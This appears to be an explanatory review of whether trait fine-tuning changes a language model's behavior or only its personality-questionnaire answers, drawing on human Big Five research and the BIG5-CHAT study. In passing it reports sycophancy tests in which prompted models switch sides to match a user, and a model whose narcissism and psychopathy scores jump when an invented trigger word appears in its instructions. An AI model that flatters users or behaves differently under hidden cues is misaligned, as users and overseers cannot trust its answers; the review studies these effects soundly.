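# Does trait fine-tuning change a language model's behavior or only its self-description?

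## What does it mean to ask whether a model's behavior changed?

Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that produce text one fragment at a time. Developers often want their chatbots to have a particular manner, such as warm, steady or blunt. One way to achieve this is trait fine-tuning, in which they train a finished model further until it shows a chosen personality trait. To check the result, they usually give the model a personality questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people and see whether its score changed.

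Suppose a developer tunes a model for high agreeableness, the trait of kind and cooperative people. Before the training, the model answered "neither agree nor disagree" to the statement that it is considerate. Now it answers "strongly agree". The developer can't tell from this new answer whether the model will concede sooner when it haggles over a used car for one customer, or be less critical of another customer's plan to put their savings into a restaurant on a street that already has three. The model might behave exactly as before and only describe itself in warmer words. It might also give in more easily when bargaining, which would matter more to the customer with the car than a change of tone.

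### Prompting and fine-tuning

Developers can also ask for a personality through trait prompting, which leaves the model unchanged and adds an instruction to the text it reads before replying. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used one sentence telling the model that it was a person with a high or low level of some trait. The effect lasts only as long as the instruction stays in the text. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which word comes next, so the effect should remain when nobody mentions the trait.

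In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply prompts with the replies they want, and training adjusts the weights to make those replies more likely. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research* (2025) describes SFT as adapting a pre-trained model to a task or domain using labeled data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the other. Older methods first trained a separate model to score replies, but DPO skips this step (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

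Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an efficient way to do either kind of training. It freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer of the network. *LoRA* (2021) calculates that the method could cut the number of weights to train in GPT-3, which has 175 billion, by a factor of 10,000.

Li and colleagues used all three. Their training set holds 100,000 short dialogues, 20,000 for each of five traits, half showing a high level of the trait and half a low one. To write them, the researchers trained helper models on about 850,000 Facebook posts whose writers had known personality scores, then used those models to shift a larger model's word choices as it replied to everyday social scenes. In one scene, a man named Sharif has helped a friend out of a difficult situation and asks how the friend feels. The highly agreeable reply includes "Your kindness and support mean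 the world to me." The disagreeable one begins "Save it, Sharif." For SFT, the model trains on replies at the desired level. For DPO, the agreeable reply is the preferred one and the disagreeable reply the rejected one, or the reverse if the developer wants a disagreeable model. Every dialogue is a single exchange, so a negotiation over several rounds is quite unlike anything in the training set.

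Shaping a model's manner is still a new specialty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers "character training" near the end, among understudied or emerging topics.

### The Big Five and its questionnaires

The five traits are the Big Five, the most widely used description of human personality. Caron and Srivastava (2022) describe them briefly in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*. People high in openness are imaginative and willing to try new things. Conscientious people are organized and plan ahead, extraverts are outgoing and energetic, and agreeable people are compassionate and tolerant. Neuroticism is a tendency toward anxiety and pessimism, and some questionnaires score its opposite, emotional stability.

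Each trait is broad. A chart in *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, a collection of psychological scales, divides agreeableness into trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness. Compliance is directly relevant to the haggling. The restaurant plan is a harder case, because tender-mindedness would favor a gentle verdict and straightforwardness a frank one. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which result would count as a change in the expected direction.

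Psychologists measure the Big Five personality traits with questionnaires called inventories. The Big Five Inventory (BFI), which PhenX Toolkit's *Personality Traits* prints in full, has 44 items. Each completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who", and the respondent rates it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A model that answers 5 to item 32, "Is considerate, kind to almost everyone", gets 5 points toward agreeableness. Agreeing with item 37, "Is sometimes rude to others", indicates low agreeableness, so the scorer reverses the answer by subtracting it from 6, and a 4 becomes a 2. The agreeableness score is the average of nine items, four of them reversed.

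Reverse scoring keeps a respondent who agrees with everything from getting a high score. A model that answered 5 to all nine items would get 5 points on five of them and 1 point on the four reversed ones, for an average of about 3.2, close to the middle of the scale. Li and colleagues used the BFI and the longer, 120-item IPIP-NEO, which has the same five answer options.

Caron and Srivastava adapted a personality questionnaire for BERT and GPT-2, early models that could not follow instructions. They turned items such as "I am the life of the party" into sentences with a gap, offered five words from "never" to "always", and recorded the word with the highest probability under the model. Putting just one completed item before the questionnaire tended to shift scores in the direction of that item. For the typical item, the correlation between the expected and observed shifts was above 0.8,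 where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The average was much lower because some items, perhaps including double negatives, shifted scores in the opposite direction.

Current models receive an item and reply with a number, but researchers still guard against effects of context. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put every item in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and averaged 30 repetitions of each item per model. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, presented the scale once from high to low and once from low to high, because the order of the options alone can change a model's answer.

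### Four kinds of measure

Personality psychologists distinguish between evidence from self-reports, reports by others, observed behavior, and life records. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to AI agents, meaning models that work through tasks step by step with software tools. For trait fine-tuning, it helps to rank the measures by how far each one is from self-description.

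Inventory answers lie closest. The model rates itself, in the vocabulary of the trait.

The next kind of test is the scenario choice, in which the experimenter describes a situation and the model picks or states an action that has no real consequences. For example, the model might be asked whether it would list the faults in a friend's weak business plan or praise the effort. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) uses 30 such items with a fixed score from 1 to 5 for every option, so scoring is a table lookup and errors can come only from how the items are written. *Measure what Matters* (2025) applies the format to police work, arguing that agreement with self-descriptive statements "need not reflect actual decision-making behavior".

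Whether a model's choice in a scenario counts as behavior is disputed. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, call it "revealed behavior". They turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 short dilemmas with two courses of action each, asked 25 existing models what they would recommend, and had another model match each free-form reply to one of the two actions. They argue that people do bring such dilemmas to chatbots, so the recommendation is what a user would receive. However, they also told the models to commit to one option, which a chatbot might not do without that instruction.

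Song and colleagues object that many tests presented as behavioral are structured much like questionnaires. Contreras goes further and treats scenario items as another form of self-report. Across Contreras's 25 models, none tuned for a trait, scenario items and plain agreement items aimed at the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07). One format therefore cannot substitute for the other. Whether a scenario item tests behavior seems to depend largely on what it asks for. A model that gives a user requested advice is performing the act, whereas a model asked how it would split ten dollars with a stranger only states a split.

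Observer ratings are further removed from self-description, because a person or another model judges text in which the model doesn't have to describe itself or its intentions. Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests that invited tendencies such as caution or long-windedness without requiring them, and collected five replies to each from every model. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. But observers may still be rating self-description if the prompt asks for it. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, open-ended prompts ask a simulated persona to recount things it has done, and a judge model scores the stories.

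Song and colleagues studied free text without rating each new reply. They took real user queries, each with five ready-made answers that earlier tests on human raters had linked to particular traits and values, and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

The measures furthest from self-description record actions with consequences, where the model's choice changes what happens next or what it scores. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, adapted a card game in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining from good cards and losing from bad ones. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gives an agent a persona and an everyday errand whose instructions never name the trait under test, then checks for the trait in what the agent leaves behind, such as the options it selected or the state of an app's files. Zhao and colleagues instead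 analyze 27,803 recorded runs of agents on real tasks, from 80 models. The patterns they found in how agents plan and write had an average absolute correlation of only 0.11 with the same models' Big Five answers. *AgentHabit* (2026) likewise found only partial agreement between 14 models' multiple-choice answers about their usual conduct in agent tasks and their recorded conduct. These last two studies compare models with one another, so they are evidence of how weakly self-reports and behavior are related, but they leave open what training toward a trait would do.

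### What training could turn out to have done

Suppose we test the agreeable model on both the inventory and the haggling. It might rate itself as kinder and also concede earlier. Most developers assume both changes when they read the inventory score.

Fine-tuning might change only a model's self-report, which researchers call a self-report–behavior gap. Han and colleagues found this gap with prompting. They told models to be agreeable, then tested for sycophancy by asking for a view on a moral dilemma, stating the opposite opinion, and checking whether the model switched sides. The prompt strongly raised self-rated agreeableness (estimated effect 3.95) but had no statistically significant effect on switching (0.03). Because these models were prompted, not fine-tuned, the result does not show that fine-tuning would have the same effect.

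Fine-tuning could also change a model's behavior without changing its questionnaire score, because that score may already be near the top of the scale. The larger of the two models that Li and colleagues used, with 70 billion weights, scored 4.6 out of 5 on agreeableness before any tuning or prompting. A questionnaire has almost no room to register a further increase in such a model, while a bargaining task has plenty.

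Finally, both might change because the model is still following a trait named in its prompt. Li and colleagues named the trait and its level in the instructions during both training and testing. Their smaller model, with 8 billion weights, scored 5.0 for agreeableness on the BFI after SFT for high agreeableness. Without this training, the same model scored 4.9 when told to be agreeable, so the high score shows little about what the training added. Training added more for low agreeableness, where the model scored 1.2 after SFT and 2.4 with the prompt alone. Testing the tuned model without the trait's name in its prompt is a simple control that would separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt.

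A cue can affect a model's answers even when it does not name a trait. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model scored low on a multiple-choice test of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but near the top when its standing instructions contained an invented word it had learned in training. Testing it in only one condition would have given a misleading picture of its personality. The questionnaire itself can also act as a cue. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models' stated intentions matched their later conduct much better when the statements were still in the same conversation. For sycophancy, the match collapsed when the statements were absent.

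### An answer is an output too

A model can answer a self-report questionnaire without inspecting itself. Its rating on an item is text that the weights make probable in that context, as is a counter-offer it makes on a used car. Strictly speaking, then, the questionnaire answer is already a narrow kind of behavior. Fine-tuning on friendly replies makes friendly text more probable in similar exchanges. Whether it also changes questionnaire ratings, or offers in the sixth round of a negotiation, depends on how far the change generalizes to situations that were not in the training data.

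Trait fine-tuning probably changes questionnaire answers easily. Song and colleagues tested eight open models without tuning them and showed that inventory items contain words that let a model recognize the trait and give the socially desirable answer. When they rewrote the items to hide the trait, the answers became less consistent. Item 32, for example, contains the words "considerate" and "kind", which may not appear in a negotiation over a car. More specific questions may predict behavior better. Kocielnik and colleagues contrast a general item about being cautious with one about intending to flip cards carefully in a particular game. When models answered the items and did the task in the same conversation, the specific items predicted behavior on three of four tasks where the Big Five predicted nothing.

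*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, left the question of how far preference training generalizes beyond its examples to future work. Human behavior doesn't provide a clear standard for judging models either, because a person's score on a broad trait only weakly predicts any single action. If a model tuned to be agreeable calls itself kind but bargains as hard as before, it may have failed to learn the trait, or it may be acting as many agreeable people do when they negotiate a price.

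## How well do people's Big Five scores predict what they do?

Judging whether a tuned model haggles like an agreeable person requires knowing how agreeable people haggle. Psychologists have studied this, and have also compared people's trait scores with the words they write, the money they share and their job performance. Most of the relationships they found are small.

### What a trait score should go with

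Psychologists can't observe agreeableness directly, so they check a questionnaire by testing whether its scores relate to other measures as a theory of the trait predicts. An outside measure that a score should predict, such as how much money someone gives away in an experiment, is called a validity criterion. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl named the full set of expected relationships the nomological network. More agreeable people, for example, should be rated as kinder by their friends, use fewer angry words and split money more generously.

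It also includes relationships that should be absent. For example, there is little reason to expect conscientious people to be especially generous to strangers. If a conscientiousness questionnaire predicted generosity well, it would probably be measuring something else, perhaps a wish to look good.

The same reasoning gives a test for models. If fine-tuning made a model rate itself as kinder and also made it write less angrily and split money more generously, without changing unrelated behavior, then "agreeable" would describe more than its questionnaire answers. Researchers already use human findings this way with prompted models. In *Interpolative Decoding*, Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025) blend the next-word probabilities that an unchanged model produces under two opposite personality prompts, which lets them adjust a trait gradually. They had models play the dictator game, in which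 one player divides $100 with a coworker who has no say, and reported that the decisions reproduced results from human research.

### Words, shared money, haggling and work

Researchers usually study word use by counting words in categories chosen beforehand, as *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* describes. One large collection covers 694 bloggers, 576 of them with Big Five scores, whose blogs averaged about 115,000 words over two years. More agreeable bloggers used fewer angry words (a correlation of −0.23) and fewer swear words (−0.21), and wrote more about family (0.19). More neurotic bloggers used more anxious words, more extraverted bloggers wrote more about friends, and more conscientious bloggers wrote more about achievement, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.17. Openness unexpectedly went with heavier use of articles such as "the" and lighter use of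 37 of the 66 word categories. Of the 330 correlations between a trait and a category, 145 were statistically significant and none was stronger than 0.23.

Generosity is easier to study in economic games, where choices affect how much money players receive. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined 770 studies of six such games. Besides the dictator game, they included the trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. They also included the public goods game, in which a group pays into a pot that grows before everyone shares it equally. Agreeable people gave and cooperated slightly more, with a correlation of 0.12 from more than 24,000 participants. The correlation was 0.07 for openness and almost exactly zero for conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. Kline,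 Bankert and colleagues (2019), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, pooled 15 experiments with nearly 2,500 observations and also found that agreeableness and openness went with prosocial behavior.

Honesty-humility, the broad trait that best predicts behavior in the games, is not in the Big Five. It is the sixth trait in the HEXACO model of personality and covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Its correlation with behavior in the games was 0.20. Thielmann and colleagues explain such differences by what a game allows a player to do. A dictator can exploit the other player at no risk, and giving in that game correlated 0.26 with honesty-humility and 0.16 with agreeableness. The second player in an ultimatum game can only accept or refuse an offer, so has nobody to exploit, and the correlation with honesty-humility was 0.02. A developer who trains for Big Five agreeableness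 and then runs a dictator game has therefore chosen the weaker of two relevant traits. Generous behavior also comes in different kinds, and *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) treats equal splitting, generosity and reciprocity separately.

Thielmann and colleagues found that almost every trait had practically the same correlation with people's choices whether the money was real or imaginary. The exceptions were narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. So choices about imaginary money seem good enough for studying how most traits relate to people's behavior. This weakens the objection, at least for people, that saying how you would split money is not a real act.

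The closest human evidence for the haggling comes from Barry and Friedman's *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (1998), in which 184 pairs of graduate business students negotiated the unit price of an industrial product. The seller was to accept no less than $10 and the buyer to pay no more than $35, so each pair had $25 to divide. Extraverted buyers did worse (−0.26), and extraverted sellers perhaps did too (−0.11). Agreeableness made little difference for buyers (−0.07) or sellers (−0.06), and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

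The extraverts' disadvantage began early in the negotiation, when their counteroffers stayed closer to the other side's opening price. Once Barry and Friedman controlled for the opening offers, extraversion no longer predicted profit. Agreeable students' counteroffers also stayed closer to the opening price, but the effect was weaker. Personality also made less difference for students who had set ambitious targets.

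Later work is more positive about personality as a predictor of negotiation outcomes. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, pooled earlier studies and concluded, against a long-standing consensus, that many traits predict outcomes. In *Big Five personality traits in simulated negotiation settings*, Falcão found that agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion mattered most, and that a trait can help or hurt depending on whether the two sides can create extra value or only divide a fixed sum. In the used-car negotiation, they can only divide a fixed sum.

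Conscientiousness is best known for predicting job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put the correlation at 0.21, down from 0.31 in a widely cited 1998 review. Earlier reviewers had often overcorrected for the fact that employers hire only some applicants, which narrows the range of scores among employees and weakens the correlation. The other four traits had correlations between 0.06 and 0.11. The correlation for conscientiousness varies a lot between settings and is close to zero in some. The average is slightly higher, at 0.25, for questionnaires that ask specifically about conduct at work.

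| Trait | Behavior | Direction | Correlation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Angry words | Fewer | −0.23 | 576 bloggers |
| Agreeableness | Words for positive emotions | More | 0.18 | 576 bloggers |
| Neuroticism | Anxious words | More | 0.17 | 576 bloggers |
| Extraversion | Words about friends | More | 0.15 | 576 bloggers |
| Conscientiousness | Words about achievement | More | 0.14 | 576 bloggers |
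| Honesty-humility (HEXACO) | Giving and cooperating in games | More | 0.20 | Thielmann and colleagues |
| Agreeableness | Giving and cooperating in games | More | 0.12 | Thielmann and colleagues |
| Openness | Giving and cooperating in games | More | 0.07 | Thielmann and colleagues |
| Conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism | Giving and cooperating in games | None | About 0 | Thielmann and colleagues |
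| Extraversion | Profit when haggling over a price | Less | −0.26 (buyers), −0.11 (sellers) | Barry and Friedman |
| Agreeableness | Profit when haggling over a price | Unclear | −0.07 (buyers), −0.06 (sellers) | Barry and Friedman |
| Conscientiousness | Profit when haggling over a price | None | 0.03 (buyers), −0.09 (sellers) | Barry and Friedman |
| Conscientiousness | Job performance | Better | 0.21 | Sackett and colleagues |
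| Agreeableness | Job performance | Better | 0.10 | Sackett and colleagues |

The blog and haggling figures are raw correlations. Thielmann and colleagues adjusted theirs for unreliable questionnaires, and Sackett and colleagues adjusted theirs for unreliable performance ratings. Both adjustments make the correlations a little larger.

### One act and many acts

Kocielnik and colleagues report that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behavior in people is usually no higher than about 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 means the trait accounts for 4% of the variation in that behavior between people. In 1968, Walter Mischel argued that questionnaires seldom predicted behavior in a given situation much better than this, and he doubted that broad traits explained much of what people do.

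Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of someone's conduct. A generous person may give little on a day when they are short of money, but such accidents tend to cancel out when we average many acts.

Two numbers determine how much averaging helps. Call the correlation of each act with the trait r, and the average correlation of the acts with each other c. The mean of k acts then correlates with the trait at

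r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

Suppose r is 0.20, c is 0.10 and we average 20 acts. The numerator is 0.20 × 4.47, or 0.89, and the denominator is the square root of 2.9, or 1.70. The correlation is about 0.53, so the trait now accounts for 28% of the differences between people in that average.

The change also makes the relationship much easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 194 people. A correlation of 0.53 requires only 27. Researchers who compare models seldom have 194 of them. With 25 models, the number in Contreras's study, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it were about 0.54 or stronger. They would usually miss a correlation as weak as those found in people.

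But averaging over more acts raises the correlation only up to a limit, r divided by the square root of c, which is 0.63 in this example. The limit would be 1 only if the trait were the one thing the acts had in common. For economic games the limit is far lower. Thielmann and colleagues report that a person's choices in different games correlate at about 0.40, so averaging over six games would raise the 0.12 for agreeableness only to about 0.17, and no number of games could raise it past 0.19.

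The blog results are similar. Word counts taken over two years of posts were stable, with an average correlation of 0.81 between random halves of each blogger's posts. Yet no trait's correlation with the word counts was stronger than 0.23. Averaging removes passing influences such as a bad week, but not lasting ones. Someone who blogs about local politics may write angrily for years without being a disagreeable person.

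### What the human figures predict for a tuned model

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's agreeableness score by two human standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average. Among Barry and Friedman's students, two standard deviations of agreeableness came to about 1.6 points on a nine-point scale. If the trait correlates 0.20 with some behavior, the relationship seen in people predicts that the behavior will change by 2 × 0.20, or 0.4 standard deviations. A model that started at the human average would then act like a person at about the 66th percentile. With the correlation of 0.12 that Thielmann and colleagues found for agreeableness in games, the predicted change is 0.24 standard deviations, which would put the model at about the 59th percentile.

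Agreeableness predicts even less about haggling. Buyers' profits had a standard deviation of $5.62 per unit and correlated with agreeableness at −0.07. A buyer two standard deviations more agreeable would therefore be expected to earn about 79 cents less per unit, on a deal with $25 to divide. If a model tuned to be that much more agreeable paid 79 cents more, its developer would probably conclude that the training had done nothing, even though the model had matched the human pattern exactly. A $10 increase would be far larger than the difference agreeableness makes in people.

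The predicted change is 0.4 standard deviations of a single act, whether it is measured in one task or averaged over 20. But people's averages over 20 tasks vary much less than their single acts do, so the same change is slightly more than one standard deviation of the average. An experimenter who runs many different tasks is much more likely to notice it.

All of this assumes that a slope found by comparing people also describes what happens when someone alters one system, which may not be true. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up will usually make more. The studies of blogs, games, haggling and work compared people with different personalities and did not change anyone's personality.

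The slope measured in people could be too high for a model. In people, a score and a behavior may share a cause. For example, an upbringing may lead someone both to share money and to describe themselves as kind. Changing only the self-description would not change how much they share. Fine-tuning on friendly dialogue might likewise change only the self-description, just as teaching job applicants which boxes to tick on a personality test doesn't make them more conscientious.

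A prediction based on human data could also be too low. Training adjusts weights that the model uses for every task, so it might produce a model that gives away everything in a dictator game, a change of several human standard deviations. Trait fine-tuning can also push scores to extremes that few people reach. Li and colleagues' smaller model, for instance, ended up at or near the ends of the agreeableness scale, where a straight line fitted to ordinary people is a guess.

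Human correlations are small partly because people differ in many other ways, including mood, income and upbringing, whereas tuned and untuned copies of a model differ only in their training. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, even a change of 0.24 human standard deviations could be easy to detect against its own variation. The figure of 0.4 is therefore useful for judging whether an observed change is large or small by human standards, but not for predicting how large the change will be.

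### Should human findings be the standard for models?

One argument for using human findings to test a model is that words like "agreeable" take their meaning from people. When a company describes its model as agreeable, customers may expect it to behave as an agreeable person would. Experimenters can use human research to predict that behavior in advance, including its drawbacks as well as its benefits. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) did this with a model that they steered, meaning they added a signal to its internal activity while it ran and left its weights unchanged. They report that steering made the model better at some social tasks and worse at others, in a pattern consistent with human personality research. A model that had only picked up a kinder vocabulary would be less likely to show the drawbacks.

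The argument is strongest when researchers want models to stand in for people. *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?* (Huang and Hadfi, 2024) simulated 1,499 negotiations between GPT-4 agents with trait prompts and concluded that the results generally agreed with human experiments. Agreeable sellers did worse in the simulation, with a correlation of −0.26, and agreeable buyers did slightly worse, at −0.06. Both directions match Barry and Friedman's students, but the sellers' correlation is about four times as large as the students'. Extraversion, the trait that hurt the students most, had no significant effect on the agents' own gains. The simulation does fairly well on agreeableness if only the directions have to match, but poorly if the sizes do too.

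A model might also match the human results by imitating popular stereotypes. Models learn from text that probably includes a lot of writing about personality, so a model prompted to be agreeable may act like a stereotypical pushover. That would fit the exaggerated result for sellers. Huang and Hadfi recognized a related risk, that a model trained on questionnaire data might score well without acting accordingly, and they chose well-studied bargaining problems to reduce it. This may not help much, since people have also written a lot about well-studied problems.

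Kocielnik and colleagues make a different objection, that broad traits are too weak a standard. If a trait has a correlation of only 0.20 with a specific behavior in people, then finding no relationship in models could reflect a poor choice of questionnaire as easily as a difference between models and people. They propose asking about a specific intention instead, which correlates with behavior at about 0.47 in people.

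Sackett and colleagues found that measures tied to the particular job, such as structured interviews (0.42) and tests of job knowledge (0.40), predict job performance best, and that general personality scores do worse. This suggests that a developer who wants to know how a model haggles should have it haggle instead of giving it a questionnaire. That is much easier with a model than with a job applicant, because the model can do it a thousand times in an afternoon.

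This seems to me the better approach for a developer with one product in mind, who has little reason to care whether the model's concessions match those of agreeable people. The match matters a great deal to a researcher who says that a model has a trait or can replace human subjects. But even the developer can use the human findings to decide which behaviors should stay the same. For example, conscientious people are no more generous than others in a dictator game, so if a model tuned for conscientiousness becomes more generous in one, the training has probably changed something other than conscientiousness.

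## What happens to questionnaire answers after trait fine-tuning?

Questionnaire scores usually move in the intended direction after trait fine-tuning. It is harder to say how much of that movement the training causes, because researchers often describe the target personality to the tuned model again when they give it the questionnaire. That description also changes an untuned model's answers.

### How Li and colleagues made their dialogues

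BIG5-CHAT is the fullest study of the question. Li and colleagues sorted Facebook posts by the writers' scores on each trait and labeled the top third "high" and the bottom third "low". They then trained one copy of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for each of the five traits. Each copy, which they call an expert generator, learned to finish a post from its first five words, given the trait and the level.

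An expert generator writes like someone on Facebook, whereas Li and colleagues wanted replies in a conversation. They therefore paired each expert with the larger LLaMA-3 model, which has 70 billion weights. Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable word. The researchers added the two models' logits, counting the expert's at half weight:

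combined logit = larger model's logit + 0.5 × expert's logit

Suppose the larger model is replying to Sharif and gives "thanks" a logit of 6 and "whatever" a logit of 5. An expert model set to low agreeableness gives them 2 and 6. Adding half of the expert's logits to the larger model's gives 7 and 8, so the reply begins with "whatever". The larger model keeps the reply fluent and on topic, and the expert changes its tone. Li and colleagues used this method to generate ten replies to each of 10,000 everyday scenes, one for each combination of trait and level.

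The researchers also checked that the method produced recognizable traits. A classifier trained on the Facebook posts identified the intended trait level in 80% of the posts completed by the expert models, against 59% of those GPT-4o-mini completed from a prompt. Two graduate students compared 200 of the BIG5-CHAT dialogues with replies that the 70-billion-weight model wrote when simply told which trait to express. They judged that the BIG5-CHAT reply expressed the trait better in 50% of cases, worse in 10%, and equally well in the rest.

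### What training added to the scores

Li and colleagues fine-tuned both sizes of LLaMA-3 on the dialogues and gave each model both questionnaires five times. The table shows scores averaged over the five traits, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first number in each pair is the score when the target was a high level of the trait, and the second is for a low level.

| Model and questionnaire | No prompt or training | Prompt only | SFT | DPO |
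|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BFI | 3.0 | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| 8B, IPIP-NEO | 3.2 | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
| 70B, BFI | 3.8 | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| 70B, IPIP-NEO | 3.5 | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

A one-sentence prompt alone produced a gap of 2.4 to 3.5 points between high and low targets, and training widened it by at most 0.3. On the larger model, the prompt had already raised the high-target score to 5.0, the top of the BFI scale, so training could only improve the low end, where it lowered the average from 1.6 to 1.3.

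Li and colleagues conclude that training induces more pronounced traits than prompting. That is true of most of the averages, but training did worse than prompting on some individual traits. After DPO, the smaller model scored 3.8 for neuroticism on the IPIP-NEO when its target was high and 3.7 when its target was low, whereas prompting alone gave 4.2 and 2.6. The study also compared the correlations between the models' trait scores with those found in people, where neuroticism, for example, tends to go with lower scores on the other four traits. SFT matched the human correlations more closely than prompting did (a distance of 1.55 against 2.10, where 0 is a perfect match), but DPO was about the same as prompting, at 2.06.

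Overlap between prompts and test items can also inflate scores. When Li and colleagues gave the larger model a list of adjectives such as "kind" and "unselfish", it scored 5.0 and 1.0 on the BFI without any training, beating every tuned model. They set this result aside because many of the adjectives also appear in the questionnaire.

### The trait's name in the test prompt

The tuned models in the table also had the trait's name and level in their prompts, as they did during training. A model can do well in this training by learning how to write when the prompt contains "agreeableness - high", without becoming more agreeable when the label is missing.

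If a developer will always include the label in the chatbot's standing instructions, testing with the label is fair, and the table shows that fine-tuning has a slightly larger effect than prompting. But if the chatbot should be agreeable to a customer haggling over a used car whatever its instructions are, scores obtained with the label can't show that it will be.

One set of results in BIG5-CHAT comes close to the missing test. Besides prompts that name the trait, Li and colleagues tried a prompt that mentions no trait and shows the model ten example replies from their dialogues. With this kind of prompt, the untuned 70-billion-parameter model averaged 4.1 for high targets and 2.2 for low ones on the BFI, compared with 4.2 and 2.1 for the SFT model and 4.2 and 2.0 for the DPO model. If the examples replaced the trait label, as they seem to have done, fine-tuning made almost no difference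 to the answers without the label. Ten long examples might also have hidden the effect of the training, so it would have been better to test the tuned models with no personality prompt.

Recent studies still give the model a target personality at test time. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) trained partly on BIG5-CHAT dialogues and supplied the target personality at test as five numbers from 0 to 100. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with untuned ones, but prompts both to act as a given personality type. Researchers also still measure traits with questionnaires. In *Fusian* (2026), the researchers saved copies of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning and used a personality test to measure how strongly each copy had the trait.

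### Replies to new scenes

Because questionnaires might miss how personality shows in language, Li and colleagues also had their models reply to scenes that were not in the training set, and the classifier judged whether each reply showed the intended trait. DPO models did significantly better than prompted ones. SFT models did about the same as prompted ones, even though SFT had produced the most human-like pattern of questionnaire scores.

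The DPO result is the best evidence in the study that fine-tuning changed something other than questionnaire answers, but it has two weaknesses. The tuned models presumably had the trait's label in their prompts here too, since Li and colleagues say they prompted the models in the training format. The classifier was also trained to recognize traits on the same Facebook posts that shaped the training dialogues. A model could therefore score well by picking up the habits of those posts, even if people did not find its replies any more agreeable.

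The researchers also tested reasoning, where the trait made a large difference with or without training. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 26% of a set of grade-school math problems when prompted to be high in neuroticism and 89% when prompted to be low in it. After DPO, the figures were 15% and 91%. The untuned model with no personality prompt solved 81%, so prompting and training both lowered the high-neuroticism score much more than they raised the low-neuroticism score.

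### Student essays and whole profiles

Li and colleagues trained and tested one trait at a time, whereas Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, trained models on all of the Big Five traits at once. They used 2,467 student essays, averaging about 770 words, whose writers had each been scored as high or low on every trait. They fine-tuned five models, from Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion weights up to GPT-3.5, to write an essay as someone with a given trait profile would. Besides SFT, they tried DPO and a similar method called ORPO on every model except GPT-3.5.

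Five traits with two levels each make 32 possible profiles. The researchers gave each model every profile, had it answer the IPIP-NEO each time, and counted a match only if all five scores fell on the correct side of the midpoint. A model that picked high or low at random for each trait would match one profile on average. A model that ignored the instructions and always gave the same answers would also match one, because those answers fit only one profile.

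Most of the tuned models matched one or two profiles. The best score in the main comparison was three, from Gemma-7B before any tuning. The same model matched two after SFT and one after DPO. An "uncensored" Llama-3.1-8B, altered to refuse fewer requests, also matched three, both with and without tuning. Even three is weak evidence of success, since random guessing would match three or more profiles about 8% of the time and Rajput and colleagues report several dozen scores. Adding half of the questionnaire's items to the training prompts, with answers that fitted the profile, did not help much either.

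The test prompts here also named the target, beginning with "Answer the question as if you are positive in openness" and continuing through the other traits. Naming the target makes success in BIG5-CHAT hard to interpret, but it makes the failure here more striking, because the models missed the profile even though the prompt stated it. Following five trait levels at once is probably harder than following one.

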